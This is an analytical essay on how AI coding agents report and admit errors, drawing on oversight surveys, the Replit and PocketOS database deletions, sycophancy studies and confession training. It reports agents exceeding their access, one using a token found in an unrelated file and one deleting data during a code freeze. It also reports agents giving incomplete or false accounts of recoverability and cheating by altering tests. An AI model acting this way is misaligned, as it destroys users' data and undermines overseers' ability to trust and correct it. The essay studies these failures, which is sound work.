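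Developers who use coding agents check some things much more carefully than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 of them for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The customer table was lost this way. A delete command may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it. Interviews with 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) revealed another shortcut, treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

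Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and have more prompts to approve. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that knowing about past failures is enough to keep people careful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from the company's coding agent. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to object when they have a whole plan to consider.

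Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most prompts, and the testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Differences between testers may also explain some of the decline, since people who click quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner. Still, if users caught only 13.6% of the silent errors they looked at, the example user who checked half of the rest would catch about 0.3 on average instead of 2.

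Interruptions give a somewhat better picture of oversight. Anthropic's earlier study found that experienced users interrupt more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The company used its own model to sort these reasons, and the categories don't show how often an interruption followed an admitted error.

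The same study found that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where involvement may be needed most. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention can therefore be a sensible response to better performance, but a company can't tell whether it is without knowing how many errors its staff missed.

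When Wu and colleagues asked about granting agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Such limits would help even when people stop paying attention. With a backup, the engineer can restore the table after the agent admits deleting it. Restricting the agent's account prevents the deletion whether or not the engineer reads the prompt.

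### The comparison that nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to have compared a first-person admission with an impersonal error message and then measured how carefully people checked the AI's later work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists 18 studies of how people deal with an AI's errors. Only six examine verification, and none varies the wording of an admission. The closest experiment is the medical one by Kim, Liao and colleagues, which compared showing people "I'm not sure" with showing them "It's not clear" before they decided on an answer.

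Researchers could fill this gap by showing every participant the same error, followed by "I deleted the wrong table", "The system deleted the wrong table" or no message. They would then put silent errors into the next task and into tasks several steps later, and record what people opened, tested and stopped. For half of the participants, they would also fix the cause and give evidence of the fix. A good message would lead people to keep checking if the fault remained and to check less if it had been fixed, so more checking alone wouldn't count as success.

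The experiment would have to be large. If each person encountered one silent error, it would take nearly 400 people per message to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who found the error, at the usual standards of statistical reliability.

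## Two deleted databases: the Replit and PocketOS confessions

In separate incidents in July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's live database and then wrote an admission that made the news. Unlike the experiments, these incidents let us compare what an agent wrote about its own error with what people later found out about it. But nobody read about the same error in different words, as people did in the experiments.

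### Replit and the recovery that was supposed to be impossible

Replit sells a tool that builds software from a user's plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent several days testing Replit's agent and posted about the results. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, by the eighth day Lemkin was working around what he called "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". He had the agent write an apology email that day, and found lies or half-truths in that too.

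By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without explicit permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, with its records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked whether it had really deleted the whole database during the freeze without his permission, the agent said yes, listed the instructions it had broken and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Asked why, it said in part that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, adds that the supposed panic was a response to empty queries (database searches that return nothing). When asked to score the disaster, the agent gave it 95 out of 100.

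Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, which made up most of the confession. The agent added details he could check, such as the number of records and the wording of the instruction. It also gave a cause he couldn't check, panic, which logs don't record. The word may loosely describe something real, if the agent got an unexpected result and ran a drastic command without investigating. It may also just be a word people often use in stories about such blunders. Either way, it gave Lemkin no idea how to prevent a repeat.

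The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data himself and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently. The frankness of the rest of the confession made the claim easier to believe, because an agent that admits to a catastrophe seems to have no reason to be wrong about the chances of recovery. Lemkin told Nolan that, knowing what he did by then, he would have challenged the agent's account and found out that it was wrong.

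Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on, and that this "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it being able to change their code. The agent had blamed its own conduct, but these changes concern what it could access, so they would protect a user whether an agent panics, misreads an instruction or fails for a reason nobody has thought of.

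### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

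The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

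Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply opened with a rule in capital letters against guessing, followed by "and that's exactly what I did". The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had not verified this or read Railway's documentation. It quoted another rule, against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them, and ended with a list of its failures under the words "I violated every principle I was given".

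By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The next day he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once the company had connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps backups elsewhere in case of disasters. The agent had used an older route into Railway's system that made the backups look unavailable.

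This confession, too, was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The agent had called the deletion of a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but the data was back two days later. The mistake was understandable, because Railway itself was telling people the same thing. Eleven days before the incident, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume and asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the same command deletes a volume immediately and permanently.

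A more serious problem is that the confession, as Crane posted it, doesn't mention the token. The agent went looking for access that nobody had given it for the task, and that was the step that most needed explaining. Someone who read only the confession would think the agent had guessed carelessly about the scope of a command, and might respond with a stricter rule about checking volume numbers. That rule wouldn't stop an agent from using another token it found.

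Agents' summaries of their work often leave out most of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' summaries with their logs in 5,851 real sessions. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven, and someone who had only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Any summary has to leave things out, and these were ordinary reports of finished work, not confessions. But an agent asked what went wrong will probably also leave out steps, and may omit the one that matters most.

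### What each party could have prevented

Several parties could have saved PocketOS's data, whatever a court would make of their shares.

| Party | Part in the deletion | What could have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Took a token from an unrelated file and deleted a volume without asking | Stopping at the credential problem and asking Crane |
| Anthropic | Developed the model | Training the model to stop more reliably before destructive actions |
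| Cursor | Built the tool around the model and advertised protection against destructive commands | Blocking such commands even when the model ignores its instructions |
| PocketOS | Kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read | Storing the token elsewhere, choosing a narrower one, and keeping a recent backup with another company |
| Railway | Carried out the deletion at once and stored backups in the same volume | Requiring confirmation, delaying deletions, and making the powers of each token obvious |

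The entry for Anthropic is an inference, since Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. The other entries draw on what Crane and Railway wrote, though they disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's process made the broad token the easiest to create. Both may be partly right. Apart from permissions for outside apps, the token types Abdelwahab lists differ only in where they work, and PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains.

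Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Readers couldn't have learned from the confession that this change was needed, because the agent described only its own failures. An agent can regret not reading the documentation, where it would have learned that wiping a volume deletes the backups, but a person could have made the same request by accident.

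### How people divided the responsibility

Crane used the agent's complete written admission as evidence against the companies involved, so in this case the confession did not shield them from his blame. "This is the agent on the record, in writing," he wrote. He argued that the agent's ability to recite the rules it had just broken proves that written rules are only advice. He called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and thought Railway's part was arguably worse than Cursor's.

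Crane did not include his own company in that list. In the original post, he wrote only that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. He conceded more when a critic accused him of blaming everyone except PocketOS. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he replied, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), and he added that the company had admitted this to its customers. He also asked whether a driver who pays for airbags that don't exist is at fault for having been in the accident. The comparison fits the protections that Cursor advertised better than it fits the token, because no vendor had persuaded PocketOS to keep the token in that file.

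In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI". The phrase presents the AI as the actor and the customer as its owner, and leaves out the model's developer. But Cooper also acknowledged in the statement that the older route lacked Railway's usual delay. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's blog post as an admission of some fault, and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

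Journalists mostly led with the agent. Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the confession, and PC Gamer's headline described the AI as "cheerfully" admitting what it had done. Computing blamed the agent in its headline, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and in the line below blamed the cloud provider for the lost backups. Two other outlets focused on the people who had set up the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traced the failure to PocketOS letting the agent run with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed a decision to give the agent access to production code. In Crane's account, however, nobody decided to give the agent this access, although somebody had left the key where the agent could find it.

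Other software users were often harder on PocketOS. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, one customer told another they should be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a discussion among FreeBSD operating system users, one person asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups. Another rejected the idea of a confession, saying one might as well claim that "my tarot deck confessed to me".

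None of this shows that the wording of the confession affected anyone's judgement. Everyone had access to the same confession, and nobody read a version in which the agent reported only that a volume had been deleted. People who blamed Railway could draw on Crane's long criticism of its design, and people who blamed PocketOS had learned about the token from the same post. Crane's own opinion of Railway changed because he got his data back, not because of the confession's wording. On Saturday he was "appalled" by Railway's response, but after the recovery he praised Cooper for stepping in fast and said he had always loved the company's tools.

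Two cases are also a poor sample. Agents have presumably deleted other databases and reported it too blandly to make the news. The Replit and PocketOS incidents may be famous partly because their confessions were quotable, which would make such confessions look more typical and more influential than they are.

### Explanations on request

Lemkin and Crane each asked the agent why it had deleted the database, as many people would ask a colleague. But a chatbot can apologise for and explain things it never did, as the blog AI Weirdness illustrates. In a new conversation, the blog's writer claimed that ChatGPT had advised a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had paid too much attention to "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It also apologised for letting cloned dinosaurs loose in Central Park and described the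 steps it was taking to contain them.

In a more ordinary but more worrying example, the writer accused ChatGPT of having told them to plant radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had not, but it explained that it had given generic advice better suited to tomatoes and beans, and promised to do better with radishes. Anyone who had really received bad advice about radishes would find that explanation convincing. The writer argues that a chatbot asked to explain an error continues the scene the user has set up, and writes what a person in that position would probably write. On this view, every chatbot apology is fiction, including apologies for errors that did happen.

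This argument goes too far for coding agents, which can usually consult their own logs. The agents at Replit and PocketOS did delete the databases, and some of what they wrote about it was specific and correct. The argument is much stronger against the reasons they gave. "I guessed instead of verifying" is what a contrite employee would write, and a model can produce it whether or not anything like a guess took place. In Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, the writer doubts that a chatbot involved in a major mistake can accurately say whose fault it was, and would take such a forceful confession as a reason to worry that the mistake was the user's own.

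People also invent reasons. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. So an engineer who asks a colleague "why did you delete it?" may get an invented reason. The question for AI is whether a model has any information about its own workings that an outsider with the same logs lacks.

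There is some evidence that it does. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which researchers trained models to prefer risky choices, and the models could then describe that preference when asked. In another experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that training can improve such self-reports, and describes tests in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices.

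Other results cast doubt on models' accounts of themselves. According to the survey, when researchers planted hints about the right answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. The PocketOS confession similarly left out an important cause. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show self-knowledge. In one, a simple program that saw only the input predicted the model's internal states as well as the model did. In the other, models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal activity from changes to the text they were given, so they may only have noticed that something was odd. Even *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes the possibility of introspection seriously, accepts that some apparent introspection is confabulation,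 meaning false explanations produced without intent to deceive.

The positive results mostly concern general tendencies, while Crane asked about one decision. A model might be able to report that it tends to delete things when it is blocked, and that claim would be useful because people could test it. One of the FreeBSD users suggested running such a test by re-creating the situation in a sealed-off environment, with fake production data as bait. If the agent took the key in 30 of 100 runs, but in only 2 when the credentials matched, Crane would know more about the cause than he could learn from any confession.

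### Admitting errors that did not happen

Both agents confessed to deletions that had really happened. But engineers often ask about an error without knowing whether there was one, and models are known to back down from correct answers when a user objects. Researchers often cite a rate of 46% for this. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) traces the figure to a 2023 study of ten models, which changed their answers that often when asked "are you sure?" Those models are long out of date, and some of the answers they changed may have been wrong.

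Newer studies therefore count both how often a model gives up a right answer after an objection and how often it corrects a wrong one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used several kinds of objection on two other small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family.

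| Model | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Lee) | 14% | 43% |
| OLMo-2 7B (Lee) | 20% | 34% |
| Qwen model (*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"*) | 42% | 13% |
| Llama model (*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"*) | 43% | 14% |

Objections made the first model in the table more accurate overall and the last two much less accurate. *Not One Belief* (2026) is consistent with the worse results, as it found that empty objections made models drop right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from how much the models could write before answering again. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, or a few sentences, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, compared with 43% when it had room to work through the question.

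An admission of error was an even less reliable sign that the model had been wrong than a change of answer was. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with something like "You're right" or "I apologize", although it usually stuck to its answer when that answer was right. The Qwen models almost never opened this way. A user who judged by these openings would think that OLMo-2 7B was usually wrong and that the Qwen models almost never were.

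Larger commercial models also differ. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, six on an arithmetic task with known answers. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, a difference of 51 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points. Sonnet mostly redid the calculation and showed its work, and those replies usually ended with the right answer. Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. So an admission deserves more belief when the model visibly rechecks its answer.

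The form of the objection also matters. On a set of moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that the models that shifted most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that shifted most when a user only expressed doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini shifted by 38 points in the first case and by 5 in the second. Claude Opus 5 hardly shifted in either. Lemkin's question asserted a whole version of events, which gave the agent more to agree with than "What happened to the database?" would have.

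*Did you lie?* (2026) describes something closer to a false confession than a model dropping a right answer on a quiz, which isn't a claim to have deleted anything. Researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about four habits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, and it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

The best evidence from real coding work is more encouraging about admissions, though inconclusive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 395 claims that agents made about their work and withdrew after a user objected. The researchers could identify what was wrong with the original claim in 339 cases. In the other 56, or 14%, they couldn't tell from the records whether there had been an error to admit. However, the sample came from reports that other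 researchers had already marked as inaccurate, so it leaves out most cases in which an agent withdrew a true claim.

One of their examples shows what a good admission looks like. An agent said it had fixed a database with missing tables. When the user restarted the server and reported the same errors, the agent reread its code and found that it discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. Unlike "I panicked", this was an explanation the user could check by reading the code, and it led directly to the repair.

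Agents also fail to admit real errors. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, agents often reported that a step was complete without mentioning any shortcomings, but 57% of those steps failed. Two Claude models admitted to gaps in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, and no other model did so in more than 37%. Engineers who wait for agents to admit errors will therefore miss many of them, though demanding admissions may produce some false ones.

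### How much an admission is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the false admissions matter. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent made an error in a task. When the engineer presses it, the agent admits 90% of its real errors, but also falsely admits to an error in 60% of the tasks it did correctly. Out of 100 tasks, 20 contain an error, and the agent admits 18 of them. It also admits to errors in 48 of the 80 correct tasks. Only 18 of the 66 admissions are true, so an admission raises the engineer's estimate from 20% to just 27%.

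| False admissions on correct tasks | Chance of an error after an admission | Chance of an error after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

The agent admits 90% of its real errors in every row, so a company that measured only how often its agent admits real errors would see no difference between the rows. In the first row, a denial is more informative than an admission, because an agent that admits fault so readily is probably right when it denies an error.

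The published figures suggest that the first row is plausible. If the engineer treats a changed answer as an admission and starts from the same 20%, the suspicion would rise to 30% with OLMo-2 7B's rates and to 44% with Qwen3-4B's. With the rates of the Qwen model in the less encouraging study, it would fall to 7%, because that model was much more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. These results are slightly too low because the studies' correction rates leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

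The calculation matters less when the error is obvious. Crane didn't need an admission to know that his database was gone, and neither does the engineer whose customer table has vanished. They need to know which command ran, with whose key, against which database, and whether anyone can undo it. The agent can copy the first three from its log, where the engineer can check them. To find out whether the deletion could be undone, Lemkin had to try the rollback and Crane had to wait for Railway.

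## What developers tell assistants to say about their errors

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including after an error. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, but without excessive self-reproach.

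Anthropic says in its announcement of the constitution that it mostly gives Claude reasons instead of bare rules, because a model that understands the reasons should cope better with new situations. It also writes that it cares about Claude's "psychological security", partly because this may affect the model's "integrity, judgment, and safety". There is a practical case for a calm report even if a model has no psychology, since the Replit agent's dramatic confession did not help Jason Lemkin get the data back.

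Anthropic's reasons for prioritizing human oversight also support plain admissions of error. The company puts oversight above Claude's other priorities because current models can act on mistaken beliefs or flawed values. People can't correct errors they don't know about, so a model that hid its errors would weaken that oversight.

A developer's published aim doesn't guarantee that its assistant will behave that way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its harshly self-critical confession at PocketOS three months after Anthropic published the constitution. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document. The founder's question and the coding tool's instructions may also have affected the confession's tone.

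### OpenAI's rules and who can override them

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that after a significant error or an unexpected side effect, a model should "immediately acknowledge the error and then course correct or ask for guidance". OpenAI considers one apology per context appropriate, because repeated apologies waste time and users may find them condescending. The model should also be forthright about its actions, especially any that would surprise a reasonable user. If there is a lot to report, it should give the main points first and a detailed record on request.

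In one of OpenAI's graded examples, a model makes an algebra mistake, notices it, corrects it and apologises. OpenAI labels this "minor issues", ranking it below a correct answer but above an uncorrected wrong answer, which counts as a violation.

These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", among that update's changes, but don't mention any change to the rules on errors or apologies.

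Each rule's level of authority determines who can override it. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product on its models, such as the shop in the example of the lost customer table. In the table below, that customer is the "deployer".

| What the model should do | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and communicate side effects | Root | Nobody in a conversation |
| Be forthright about its actions | User | OpenAI, the deployer or the user, by explicit instruction |
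| Acknowledge significant errors at once | User | OpenAI, the deployer or the user, by explicit instruction |
| Apologise only once per context | Guideline | The same parties, even by implication |
| Express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I'm not sure" | Guideline | The same parties, even by implication |

A deployer could therefore tell its chatbot not to volunteer errors to customers, and the model might comply. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, which leaves the deployer responsible for the instruction. The root-level rule gives more protection, but it mostly covers what the model does before an error. It recommends reversible actions and lists possible precautions for irreversible ones, including backups, trial runs, and a clear record of what the model did and how to undo it. Any of these could have saved the customer table or made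 it easier to restore.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's own tests of how well they follow it. Outside researchers built *SpecEval* (2025) to compare models' behaviour with their developers' published rules.

### Rewarding a separate confession

A model can learn to hide errors if its training rewards answers that merely look good. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called confessions that is meant to counter this. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues give the details in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025).

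The model first answers a request as usual, and a grader scores the answer. The model then receives another message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any doubts. Another grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the answer's score.

Suppose a model earns one point for code that passes a set of tests, and it cheats by changing the tests. If a single score covered both the code and the report, the model could lose its point by admitting the cheat. With separate scores, it keeps that point and can earn another for an honest report. However, this method gives the model no reason to stop cheating.

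The training also depends on the honesty grader. If a false confession could convince the grader as easily as a true one, the training would reward both. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to score well, since a convincing lie takes more work. They consider this assumption most plausible for flagrant misbehaviour.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it for invented facts, broken instructions, scheming and attempts to cheat its grader. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI reports that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

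That 4.4% figure understates how often the model fails to confess after misbehaving, because it also counts the cases in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine. If it misbehaved in only 10%, it would have failed to confess almost half.

A model also can't confess an error it hasn't detected. The PocketOS agent deleted the database using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. A confession organised by instruction would include the token only if the model recognised an unwritten rule against using such keys. Honesty training has to discourage false confessions as well as concealment, since *Did you lie?* later found that another model confessed to habits nobody had trained into it.

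Unlike the confessions at Replit and PocketOS, these begin with a routine request that doesn't assume anything went wrong, whereas Lemkin's question contained most of the answer. A company could also send the reports to its own monitoring staff, who need to know which instruction the model broke and don't need an apology.

### The case against "I"

Most of OpenAI's suggested phrases for doubt, such as "I don't know" and "I think", use the first person. Some designers have argued for decades against computers doing this. In 1993, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised against letting computers call themselves "I" and against describing them with verbs such as "know", "think" and "understand". *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) includes his advice in an inventory of ways to make generated text less humanlike.

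To build the inventory, the researchers reviewed earlier work and recruited 350 people in the United States. Each participant read four examples of text from language models, marked what seemed human, and rewrote the text to seem less human. The 700 examples came from public collections, and two participants judged each one. At least one of the two found something humanlike in about 80% of the examples. Participants linked 46% to feelings or opinions, 42% to social skills, 40% to thinking and 38% to a sense of self.

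Removing "I" deals directly with only some of this. Cheng and colleagues point out that "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, empathy for the user and a self. An error report that begins "Unfortunately, a terrible mistake has occurred" contains no pronoun but still sounds upset. There is also little evidence that such changes work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, only five tested whether the changes made the text seem less human.

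Cooperman (2026) makes a popular version of the argument against chatbots saying "I" in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*. She thinks the word turns a search for information into a relationship, and that users who find a chatbot easy to talk to become less sceptical. When she asked ChatGPT about this, it defended "I misunderstood your question" as shorter and clearer than "The model was unable to understand the question". She suggested "Could you please rephrase that" instead, and ChatGPT agreed that this was more precise because it focuses on "the problem rather than the speaker".

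"I misunderstood your question" places the fault with the program, while Cooperman's wording, "Could you please rephrase that", omits the fault and asks the user to reword the question. That omission is a disadvantage in an error report. Cooperman's wording suits an unclear question, but if the question was clear, the user isn't told that the program misread it and may blame its wording. ChatGPT's agreement isn't much evidence either way, because chatbots often give in when a user objects.

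### A voice without a self

*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) argues that coding agents should report results like a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, and not present themselves as colleagues. Miller thinks "I've fixed the bug" implies that somebody has checked the repair, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the engineer to check it.

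Miller wrote seven rules for this style and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4 with 30 programming tasks, such as explaining an error or reviewing code. Miller ran each task 13 times with the rules and 13 times with no special instructions, for a total of 780 conversations. Each conversation had a task and one short follow-up, such as "OK." or a question about unusual cases. Miller then used software to count humanlike words and phrases outside the code.

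| Rule | Example of what it excludes | Count without the rules | Count with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first person | "Let me read the file" | 735 | 1 |
| No emotion or apology | "Unfortunately, the test fails" | 119 | 0 |
| No hedges that imply a doubter | "It seems like it might be" | 116 | 23 |
| No implied preferences | "It would be better to" | 3 | 1 |
| No implied memory | "As mentioned earlier" | 4 | 6 |
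| No conversational framing | "So the issue is" | 178 | 2 |
| No pleasantries | "Happy to help" | 78 | 0 |
| All seven | | 1,233 | 33 |

The first-person rule accounted for about 60% of the markers. Some of the remaining 33 were false alarms, such as "could be shorter" in a remark about code. Replies also became 49% shorter, from an average of 528 words per conversation to 267.

The experiment shows that a company can get this style from at least one model just by asking for it, but not that the style is better. The instructions prohibited the kinds of wording that the software counted, so a large fall in the count mainly means that the model followed them. Miller also used a second language model to score how human the text seemed, and that score fell too, but he acknowledges that his adaptation of the method favours lower scores, especially for text without "I".

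Miller didn't measure whether the shorter replies were as correct or complete, so some of the missing words may have been useful warnings. He didn't test whether engineers checked the output more often, which he calls the most pressing open question. He also didn't test long sessions in which an agent runs commands and reports on them, like the one in which the customer table disappeared.

In one example, Miller tells the model to write "The test passes" instead of "I verified that the test passes". The same change could remove useful information from an error report. The longer sentence means that the program ran the test, which the engineer can check in the log, while the shorter one could be a test result or a guess. Miller's rules would allow "Test run at 14:05: passed", which includes the evidence without using "I", but a model told only to avoid "I" might leave that evidence out.

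### The case for "I"

The practical case for "I" is that it is short and, in a conversation with one assistant, identifies which part of the system acted. An engineer can tell from "I deleted the table" that the assistant did it, but not from "The table was deleted." "The assistant deleted the table" is just as clear but sounds odd from the assistant itself.

The advantage shrinks when a report leaves the conversation. If the engineer forwards it to the shop's owner, "I" could seem to mean the engineer. If several agents worked on the task, it could mean any of them. A log should therefore record the agent, its model and the account it used, even if the message on the engineer's screen uses "I".

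*Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page in Microsoft's design toolkit, also recommends first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce overreliance. It bases this advice on the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in which first-person doubt reduced overreliance, but not significantly more than impersonal doubt did. The experiment therefore gives better support for expressing doubt than for doing so in the first person. Microsoft warns that such measures can backfire and says companies should test them with their own users.

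The two companies disagree on one detail, the use of percentages. Microsoft's examples include "I am 60% confident that…", whereas OpenAI tells its models not to express doubt in percentages unless someone asks. The 60% figure is useful if about 60% of the answers given with it are correct. Without evidence of that, the figure makes a guess look more precise than it is.

The choice of pronoun in an error report probably matters less than the content. A company could follow Shneiderman's advice or OpenAI's and still produce a report that gives the engineer nothing to check.

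### Rewriting an apology

Suppose the assistant that deleted the customer table first wrote:

> I'm so sorry. I made a terrible mistake, and it won't happen again.

A more useful report, with some invented details, might be:

> I deleted the customer table from the live database at 14:02. The log shows the command and the database address, which came from an old settings file. It shows no check of the address before the command ran. You approved the command at 14:01, but the approval prompt described the target as "old test data" and did not show the address. The account I used has permission to delete live tables, and I don't know who granted it. I also don't know whether last night's backup is complete. Could you please check the backup and the two other commands I ran today with the same address? I have stopped work. You or the database's owner should decide how to restore the table.

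None of the studies tested this report as a whole. Some of the changes have supporting evidence, mostly indirect, and the others are judgements.

| Change | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "it won't happen again" | Evidence, from robots | Trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair |
| Remove "I'm so sorry" | Judgement | The engineer can't check it or act on it |
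| State the action, with "I" | Judgement | It identifies what happened and which program did it |
| Cite the log | Judgement | Agents' reports often contain false claims, so the engineer needs a way to check |
| State what is unknown | Evidence, indirect | First-person doubt reduced overreliance on medical answers, and the agents at Replit and PocketOS were both wrong about recovery |
| Name the approval and the account's permission | Judgement | They show where people could have prevented the deletion |
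| List what to check | Evidence, indirect | Descriptions of where a system fails helped people find errors, while general reminders had weak effects |
| Leave the next decision to a person | Judgement | An agent that has just confused two databases shouldn't repair one of them unsupervised |

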